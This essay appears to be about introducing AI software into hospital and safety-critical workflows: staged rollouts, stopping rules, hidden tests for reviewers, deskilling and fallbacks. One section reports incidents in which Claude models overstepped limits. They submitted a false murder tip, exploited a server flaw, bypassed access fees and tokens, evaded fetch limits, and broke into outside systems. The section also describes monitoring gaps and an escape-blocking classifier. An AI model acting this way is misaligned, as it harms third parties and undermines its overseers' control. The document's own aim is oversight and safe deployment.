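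London is an imperfect test of introducing everything at once. The software was unfinished, its supplier had never built anything so large, and the training was patchy, so a slower launch might still have failed. But the investigators thought the design's principles were sound. They advised the service to take up to four years and to leave three things until last: allocation by call-takers, running London as one area, and fully automated management of the fleet. The first and third depended most on the computer being right.

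### Electronic orders in children's hospitals

Hospitals had a similar experience with computerised order entry, in which doctors type orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them on paper. There is fairly good evidence that this helps adults. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled 16 studies and found 54 per cent fewer medication errors than with paper (risk ratio 0.46, 95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.60). In the six studies that also counted injuries from such errors, injuries fell by 53 per cent.

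Thirteen of the 16 studies simply compared hospitals before and after the change, and few described how the hospital introduced the system. Nuckols and colleagues also left out children and, where they could, drugs given at the wrong time, which they considered less risky.

At the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, however, timing may have been the important factor. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) report in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* that the hospital introduced a commercial order-entry system on every ward within six days. Among children transferred there from other hospitals for specialist care, 39 of 1,394 (2.80 per cent) died in the 13 months before the change, and 36 of 548 (6.57 per cent) died in the five months after it. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After adjustment for other factors that affect mortality, the odds of death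 were 3.28 times as high after the change (1.94 to 5.55).

The hospital had changed much more than how doctors wrote orders. Staff used to order drugs for a child who was still on the way, but the new system accepted no orders until staff had registered the child on arrival. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists this among five changes that came with the software, along with moving drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) cites a commentary which adds that a single order could take one to two minutes to enter, and that nurses spent a lot of time at terminals away from the bedside. An inventory of the old process should have recorded that staff ordered ahead so that treatment would be waiting for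 a child who might not have long to live.

Seattle's children's hospital introduced order entry in 2003 without a similar rise in deaths. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, compared death rates in its intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after. The rate fell from 4.22 to 3.46 per cent overall and from 9.6 to 6.29 per cent among transferred children, but neither fall was statistically significant.

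Both hospitals had bought Cerner's PowerChart. According to The Health Care Blog's *It's not how big your cross is, it's where you put it* (2006), Seattle's intensive care staff had helped to design, build and introduce their version. Pittsburgh had launched without critical care order sets, which are ready-made lists of the usual orders for a condition that save the doctor from entering each one.

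The two hospitals differed in too many ways for a comparison of them to count as an experiment. Seattle's study included only 284 transferred children, all in intensive care, while Pittsburgh's covered transferred children throughout the hospital. The experts who compared them in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) called the two studies "almost non-comparable". In a before-and-after study like Pittsburgh's, a run of sicker children can also look like an effect of the software, though the adjustment guards against this to some extent.

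The timing of Pittsburgh's extra deaths also suggests that the introduction was more to blame than the product. They all came in the first three months, according to Christopher Longhurst, who ran clinical computing at Stanford's children's hospital (Healthcare Innovation, *CPOE and Patient Safety*, 2013). Stanford launched the same company's system in 2007 after studying Pittsburgh, Seattle and others. Before launch it chose 32 measures to report to its board, including deaths and the time from an urgent order to its result. In the 18 months after launch its death rate was 20 per cent lower, although Longhurst told Stanford Medicine (2010) that this was a correlation, because the hospital was making other improvements at the same time.

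These hospitals are good evidence that preparation matters. They are weaker evidence on whether to introduce a workflow in stages because, as far as anyone has reported, Seattle differed in who designed the system and what was ready on the first day.

### Four stages

The reason to introduce a new workflow in stages is that planners always miss something. If the hospital has overlooked a step as important as Pittsburgh's advance orders, it should find out while the old process still protects its patients. The table sets out four stages for the hospital that wants software to read its routine prescriptions.

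| Stage | What the hospital does | Which process protects the patient | Example of a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The software checks live prescriptions, but nobody on the wards sees the results | The old one | The software misses more errors than the design assumed |
| Parallel running | A second team handles the same prescriptions in the new way, and the hospital compares the two | The old one | The new team lets through more dangerous errors, or takes longer over urgent drugs |
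| Limited release | One ward relies on the new process, with enough pharmacists on duty to take over | The new one, on that ward | A dangerous error reaches a patient, and the old process would probably have stopped it |
| Expansion | More wards join, a few at a time | The new one, on the wards that have joined | Results on a newly added ward are worse than on the first |

A silent trial costs little and is nearly harmless, but it becomes awkward when the software flags a lethal dose that the pharmacist has approved. The hospital can't let the patient take that dose for the sake of the trial, so someone away from the wards should see these disagreements within minutes and call the ward when necessary. The hospital should still record that the pharmacist missed the error.

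But a silent trial tests only the software. It would not have shown that children in Pittsburgh were waiting longer for drugs, because the delay came from what people had to do. Parallel running tests the people as well. It needs nearly twice as many staff, so the hospital might run it on 50 prescriptions a day instead of all 300. The second team may also be less careful because they know their decisions won't be used, or more careful because someone is watching. And some steps, such as giving a dose, can't be done twice.

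London's ambulance service could have run the new design in a second control room that took the same calls but sent no ambulances. The computer's record of the fleet would probably have started to go wrong on the first busy morning, but no patient would have depended on it.

Limited release is the first stage in which anyone relies on the new process. An ordinary adult ward is a better place to start than intensive care, because staff there have more time to notice and undo an error. If the hospital randomly chooses which weeks the ward uses the new process, it can fairly compare those weeks with the others, as the English hospitals did when they switched X-ray prioritisation on and off by the day. It should also turn the software off on a day when it has extra staff to see whether the pharmacists can take over, because London's untested backup failed when it was needed.

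As the workflow expands to more wards, each ward needs its own check on the results. Software that does well with adults' doses may do badly with children's, and a process that works by day may fail at night, when the hospital has fewer pharmacists.

The hospital has to write its stopping rules before each stage begins, before it knows which answer it will want. MASAI's researchers set in advance the detection rate at which they could halt their trial. The person who applies the rule should not also be responsible for the launch date. In London, the managers who decided to go ahead were under heavy pressure to improve response times and believed the new system would help more than anything else.

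### How many cases are enough

A stopping rule needs a number of cases, and the rule of three gives one. Suppose the true share of dangerous errors that the new process misses is *p*. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the miss rate that a clean record can rule out with 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a miss.

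The only relevant cases are prescriptions that contained a dangerous error for the process to miss. If one prescription in 100 does, the hospital gets three relevant cases a day and needs 1,000 days, or nearly three years. A project team in a hurry might count all prescriptions and announce after ten days that it had processed 3,000 without a miss. But only about 30 of those would have contained a dangerous error, and 30 cases without a miss can only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent.

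Three years is too long because each new version of the model restarts the count. Ten similar hospitals could pool their cases and finish in 100 days if they were confident that their patients and prescribing were alike.

Showing that the new checks are at least as good as the old process takes much less time. The pharmacists missed 13 per cent of dangerous errors. If the new checks missed five out of 100, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that their true miss rate was no more than about 10 per cent. At three dangerous errors a day, the hospital would have 100 cases in about five weeks.

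Five weeks of results would reveal almost nothing about rare errors, though. If a tenfold overdose turns up once a month, the hospital can't wait for 100 of them. During the silent trial, it can instead give the software prescriptions that contain such errors, written for fictitious patients. If the software fails this test, it shouldn't move to the next stage. Even if it passes, it may still miss real mistakes, which are messier than invented ones.

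The arithmetic also depends on someone noticing missed errors. If the software and the pharmacists overlook the same error, both appear to have been right about that prescription. So someone else who has seen neither verdict should slowly check a random sample of prescriptions against the patients' notes.

Hospitals should expect false alarms from a strict rule, because a process that misses only 1 in 10,000 cases still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 3,000. A first miss should therefore lead to a pause and an investigation, and the hospital should decide beforehand what will happen next. Supporting the same 1-in-1,000 claim takes about 4,750 cases if there is one miss and about 6,300 if there are two. A team that keeps extending the trial until it gets the figure it wants can eventually approve a process that misses too many cases.

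### When stages do harm

Hammer's impatience is partly justified, because testing a better process means withholding it from people. In the hospital with three dangerous errors a day, if the old process misses 13 per cent of them and the new one 5 per cent, each 100 days of testing lets through about 24 errors that the new process would have stopped. But if the new process turned out to miss 40 per cent, switching over at once would have let through 81 more errors than before in the same 100 days. Introducing the process in stages is justified as long as the second outcome is a real possibility. That outcome is much less likely after a good silent trial and a good parallel run, and a hospital that then keeps the new process to one ward for another year out of habit is probably harming patients.

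Running two processes in one building also creates hazards. Al-Dorzi and colleagues studied a hospital in Riyadh that introduced order entry in its adult intensive care unit while the rest of the hospital stayed on paper. The unit had spent a year preparing its order sets, and its death rate did not change (adjusted odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.7 to 1.3), though the study could not reliably detect a rise of less than about five percentage points. But junior doctors rotated in from wards that used paper, so the hospital had to keep training them. A doctor who moves between two systems may assume that the software has checked a dose when it hasn't.

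Converting a whole ward is safer than converting half the pharmacists on every ward, because fewer people and patients cross the boundary between the old and new workflows, so there are fewer misunderstandings. The FAA can replace paper flight strips one control tower at a time because each tower does most of its work internally.

A few changes can't safely be made in stages. In September 1967, after four years of preparation, the whole of Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one night. Sweden kept most traffic off the roads for several hours and lowered speed limits afterwards. A hospital that must switch everything at once can take similar precautions by postponing planned operations and bringing in extra staff for the first weeks.

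### Alternating weeks at Boeing

The FAA has recently given Boeing back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates in stages, based on evidence. Every new aircraft needs one of these certificates to confirm that it is safe to operate. The FAA used to let Boeing staff issue them on its behalf, but withdrew that authority for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults.

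In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that the two had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and on 20 July Boeing took over the certificates for all new 737 MAXs and 787s. FAA inspectors still audit the factories.

Alternating weeks make a fair comparison because both sets of inspectors see aircraft from the same factories in the same months. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, their weeks should have produced fewer findings. But with alternate weeks the FAA could compare only the general pattern of findings, and a defect that both teams always overlooked would not have shown up. In parallel running, both teams would have inspected the same aircraft, and the FAA could have seen which defects one team found and the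 other missed. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) therefore overstates the comparison when it refers to "parallel inspections" that reached the same conclusions.

Boeing's staff also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing results, so they had good reason to be thorough. The FAA has not said how many findings each side made or how closely the figures had to match. Even so, Boeing now had to earn its authority back by matching the results of the inspectors it would replace. When Boeing cut its own inspections in the late 2010s, the FAA could find no process for deciding whether removing one was justified.

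### Rules that already require caution

Managers in many of these organisations cannot follow Hammer's advice exactly, because the law requires them to assess a change before making it, a process engineers call management of change.

Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard has required chemical plants and refineries in the United States that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to assess changes to their chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making them. The plant must set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also train the affected workers before starting up. A "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for another that meets the same specification, is exempt. A plant would be wise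 to treat an update to an AI model as a change, because the new version will make different mistakes, even though a supplier might want to call it a replacement in kind on the grounds that the product has the same name and does the same job.

American nuclear plants work under a stricter rule, section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. An operator needs the commission's approval to change the plant or the procedures described in its safety report unless the change passes a set of tests. The change must not, for example, increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally, or create the possibility of a type of accident that the safety report did not consider. Software can fail the second of these tests in a way that a pump would not, because if two safety systems that are meant to back each other up run the same program, one fault can disable both. An executive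 order of May 2025 directed the commission to overhaul its regulations, so operators need to check the current wording.

US airlines must run a safety management system, and in 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers. When a company introduces a new system or revises an old one, it has to look for hazards, judge whether its planned controls would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and check that the controls work. The FAA says it will monitor how well Boeing does this.

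The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

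These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The first group includes AI that manages critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, and AI that dispatches ambulances. The second includes medical devices, which would usually cover software that checks prescriptions. The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to aviation, but the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

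None of these rules requires an organisation to run the new process alongside the old one. But a hospital that must name someone to oversee its software needs to know whether that person can do the job, and running both processes in parallel is a safe way to find out. The hospital can give the overseer the software's real output of 300 prescriptions a day, plant some errors in it, and count how many of those errors the overseer catches.

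## Watching the new workflow and knowing when to go back

Once every ward uses the new workflow, the hospital can no longer compare it with the old process running alongside. If the pharmacists begin to miss more errors, no second team will notice, and a missed error may leave no trace unless it hurts someone. The hospital has to judge the workflow by indirect signs, most of which could mean either that it is working well or that it is working badly.

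| What to measure | Change to look into | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often staff overrule the AI | Fewer overrides | The software makes fewer mistakes | Staff have stopped looking for mistakes |
| How long a review takes | Shorter reviews | Staff have learned what to look for | Staff approve without reading |
| The backlog at each check | It disappears, though nobody hired more staff | Fewer cases need checking | Reviewers are hurrying |
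| Staff workarounds | Private notes, data entered twice | Staff have found a better method | The designers left out something staff need |
| Near misses reported | Fewer reports | Fewer errors | Staff no longer notice errors, or no longer report them |
| Hidden test cases with known answers | Staff catch fewer | The latest tests were harder | Staff check less carefully |

A computer can log overrides, review times and backlogs, but reviews could average 50 seconds even if a third of them took only five. The hospital should therefore count the reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the prescription and the patient's kidney results.

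Logs rarely record workarounds, so whoever watched the old workflow has to come back and watch the new one. At Maastricht, Mackay's team learned more about the electronic strips from notes that controllers wrote on the backs of old paper strips than from their host. Near-miss reports depend on staff taking the trouble to write them, so a rise in the first months may only mean that staff are paying attention. A hospital that praises wards for low numbers will get fewer reports, even if near misses are just as common.

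### A better tool or a less careful checker

Suppose pharmacists approve or overrule each of the software's *N* recommendations. The software gets a share *w* of them wrong, and the pharmacists catch a share *d* of those errors. If they overrule nothing else, they make *N*·*w*·*d* overrides. The hospital can count the overrides, but it can't work out *w* and *d* individually from that count.

At launch, the software makes 300 recommendations a day. Over about a month it makes 10,000, of which 200 are wrong, and the pharmacists catch 87 per cent of those errors. Some months later, the number of overrides has halved.

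| | At launch | Later, if the software improved | Later, if the pharmacists became careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Overrides | 174 | 87 | 87 |
| Wrong recommendations let through | 26 | 13 | 113 |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 87% | 87% | 43.5% |

A manager who saw only the overrides would be pleased even if careless pharmacists were letting through more than four times as many wrong recommendations as at launch.

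The hospital can tell the two apart with hidden test cases. Once a day, someone adds a prescription for a fictitious patient to the queue, with a wrong recommendation attached, and records whether the pharmacist overrules the recommendation. After 30 tests the hospital should expect about 26 overrides if the pharmacists are as careful as before, and about 13 if they have become as careless as in the table. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Airports use a similar method, in which software inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag and logs whether the screener spots it.

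The tests also let the hospital estimate the errors it can't see. Once it knows *d*, the number of wrong recommendations let through is

overrides × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

which gives 13 if *d* is 87 per cent and 113 if it is 43.5 per cent.

Thirty tests are enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. The hospital would need about 160 tests, or more than five months at one a day, to have a four in five chance of noticing a fall from 87 to 80 per cent. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the tests are easier than real errors, so whoever writes them should copy mistakes the software made during the silent trial. Pharmacists sometimes overrule correct recommendations, which inflates the count, so someone should review a sample of the overrides.

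Staff should know that some orders are tests but not which ones, and the computer must cancel each fictitious order before anyone prepares the drug. If managers use the scores to punish people, the pharmacists will put their effort into spotting the tests.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Hidden tests measure how well people check the software, but not how well they would do the work without it. The best-known evidence on how well they work unaided comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that marks suspicious spots raised this share from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

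In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without it, and compared the three months before it arrived with the three months after, when the doctors were using it for some of their other patients. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. If the software caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found.

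Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations. The study compared the two periods without randomising, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier after the change. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further research rather than an established effect. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of looking less. In another experiment, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when software was marking polyps for them.

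Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of patients before they had the software, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

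This is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it. The others were still learning, and the experience they gained during the study could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Even for the experienced group, the adjusted results are compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, which is not much smaller than the Polish one.

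The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring for a doctor who moves to a hospital without it, but less so for a hospital whose software fails, because its pharmacists would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

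Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years, though doctors may have improved for other reasons. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reasonably calls the evidence inconsistent.

### Practising the fallback

The hospital shouldn't wait for researchers to settle this. The colonoscopy doctors still examined the bowel themselves every day. A pharmacist who hasn't read a routine prescription for a year has had much less practice, so Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies more strongly.

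The hospital could pick 30 of the 285 routine prescriptions at random each day and have pharmacists read them without seeing the software's verdict. At four minutes each, this takes two hours. It keeps the pharmacists in practice and gives the hospital an independent check on the software.

Practice may not be enough, though. The Polish doctors each did an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after the software arrived, and their detection rate still fell. So the hospital should hide some errors among the 30 prescriptions and track how many the pharmacists find. It should also keep running the switch-off test from the limited release, sometimes at night, because reading a few prescriptions in a quiet room does little to prepare pharmacists for reading 300 while the wards are phoning them.

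### A false tip in Philadelphia

A fallback helps only if someone notices in time that the hospital needs it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that call to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic reportedly took more than two months to find out, so most of the delay was in detection.

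Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such incidents into four kinds: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says most of these were "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

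In Philadelphia the harm was small because the site's records had the tip marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. But that also meant no detective rang Anthropic to complain. Errors can go unreported in a hospital too, if a careful nurse corrects the software's wrong dose every night and tells nobody. Staff need a quick way to record the errors they catch, including those that did no harm.

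Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fault in the company's own monitoring. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. It had chosen transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but it missed others in which Claude also had it. One of those contained a break-in from January, which the company found in August. A hospital that audited only the prescriptions it considered risky could likewise miss errors in the rest.

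Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The search also found the four known break-ins again, which is a reason to trust it, just as a good score on hidden tests is a reason to trust a pharmacist.

The faulty software in the earlier example mishandled one prescription in 1,000, so its errors would reach about 24 patients in 81 days. The random sample of 30 prescriptions a day would take about 33 days on average to include the first mishandled one. The hospital should therefore also run a fixed set of prescriptions with known answers through the software every night. A fault that affects anything in the set will then show up by morning.

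Even a night is too long to wait to catch the worst errors. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that acts when a model aggressively tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A table of maximum doses can do the same for a tenfold overdose. Both work only on dangers that someone has thought of, so a model that was allowed on the web and misused a form there would presumably have got past the classifier.

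### Who can order a return, and to what

In response to the October findings, Anthropic partly retreated, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures (PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, 2026). In the summer, it had similarly required reassigned teams to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

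A company can manage without live web access for a few weeks, but a hospital can't stop checking prescriptions, so it has to decide in advance what it will go back to and for how much of the work.

| Sign | What returns to the old process | What must happen before the software resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The software fails a known-answer test that it used to pass | That kind of prescription, on every ward | Someone finds the cause, and the software passes new tests of the same kind |
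| A dangerous error reaches a patient, and the old process would probably have stopped it | That kind of prescription, on every ward | An investigator shows why the new checks missed it |
| Pharmacists on a ward catch 21 or fewer of 30 hidden tests in a month | The whole ward | They do better after a change to the work, not just a reminder to be careful |
| Pharmacists working without the software fall below the old standard | Enough routine prescriptions to restore their skill | Their unaided results recover |

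The last row applies even when the software is working perfectly. If a hospital's pharmacists can't do the work without it, the hospital has lost its fallback, and it is better to find this out before anything else goes wrong.

The threshold of 21 is based on the assumption that the workflow is safer than the old process only while pharmacists catch at least 70 per cent of the software's mistakes. If their true rate is 87 per cent, they will still catch 21 or fewer by chance in about one month every seven years. If it is 43.5 per cent, the first month's result will almost certainly trigger the rule. At 70 per cent, a single month would trigger it only slightly more than half the time, so several mediocre months in a row should also count as a reason to go back.

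The senior pharmacist on duty should be able to order a return to the old workflow at once, without asking anyone or having to justify a false alarm. Nurses should be able to stop the software for their own patient. Resuming the new workflow should be harder, and the decision should belong to someone who isn't responsible for the savings the software was supposed to bring.

Even a false alarm takes up pharmacists' time. If reading a prescription takes four minutes, the extra 285 a day will take 19 hours, which is the work of nearly three pharmacists. They will probably have to be taken off complicated patients on the wards, so the hospital should decide beforehand which of that work can wait.

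Going back to the old process also requires records that it can start from. A pharmacist who switches to paper at noon has to know what every patient is taking then, so the computer should regularly print a list of current drugs and doses for each ward. Someone also has to keep the old written procedure up to date as drugs and wards change. London's ambulance service could fall back on paper in 1992 partly because its staff had been using it only days before.

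After some years the hospital may be unable to return to the old process, because the people who ran it have retired and new staff have never seen it. It should then stop counting on that process as a fallback and plan to reduce its workload to a safe level instead, for example by postponing operations and sending new patients elsewhere.

### When the model changes

A new version of the model makes much of this evidence out of date. The hospital can't compare the override rate with last month's, because a drop may only reflect the change in software. The hidden tests copy the old version's mistakes, and staff learned when to doubt that version, so both may miss new kinds of mistakes.

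The hospital should first run the known-answer prescriptions through both versions and compare the errors one by one. Suppose that out of 200 dangerous prescriptions the old version missed 26 and the new one misses 13. Five of those 13 may be prescriptions that the old version caught. The nurse's bedside check was designed around the old version's 26 misses, so possibly nobody is looking for those five. If they are serious, the hospital has to assign someone to catch them before it accepts the update.

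After that, the new version should go through another silent trial, and the hospital should test again how well pharmacists do when they can see its output. If the new version passes, the hospital writes new hidden tests, tells staff which mistakes have become rarer and which more common, and restarts its counts from zero. For the first weeks, it should also read a larger random sample than usual.

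Suppliers sometimes change the software without announcing it. The nightly set of known answers helps detect this too, because a different answer to the same prescription is a sign that something has changed. Some models vary their answers slightly between runs, so the hospital first needs to learn how much variation is normal.

If a new version fails, the hospital would rather return to the previous version than to the old process. It can do this only while the supplier still offers that version. A silent trial takes about five weeks, so the contract should keep the previous version available for much longer than that after each release. Otherwise, the hospital will have to choose between relying on software it hasn't finished testing and reading 300 prescriptions a day by hand.
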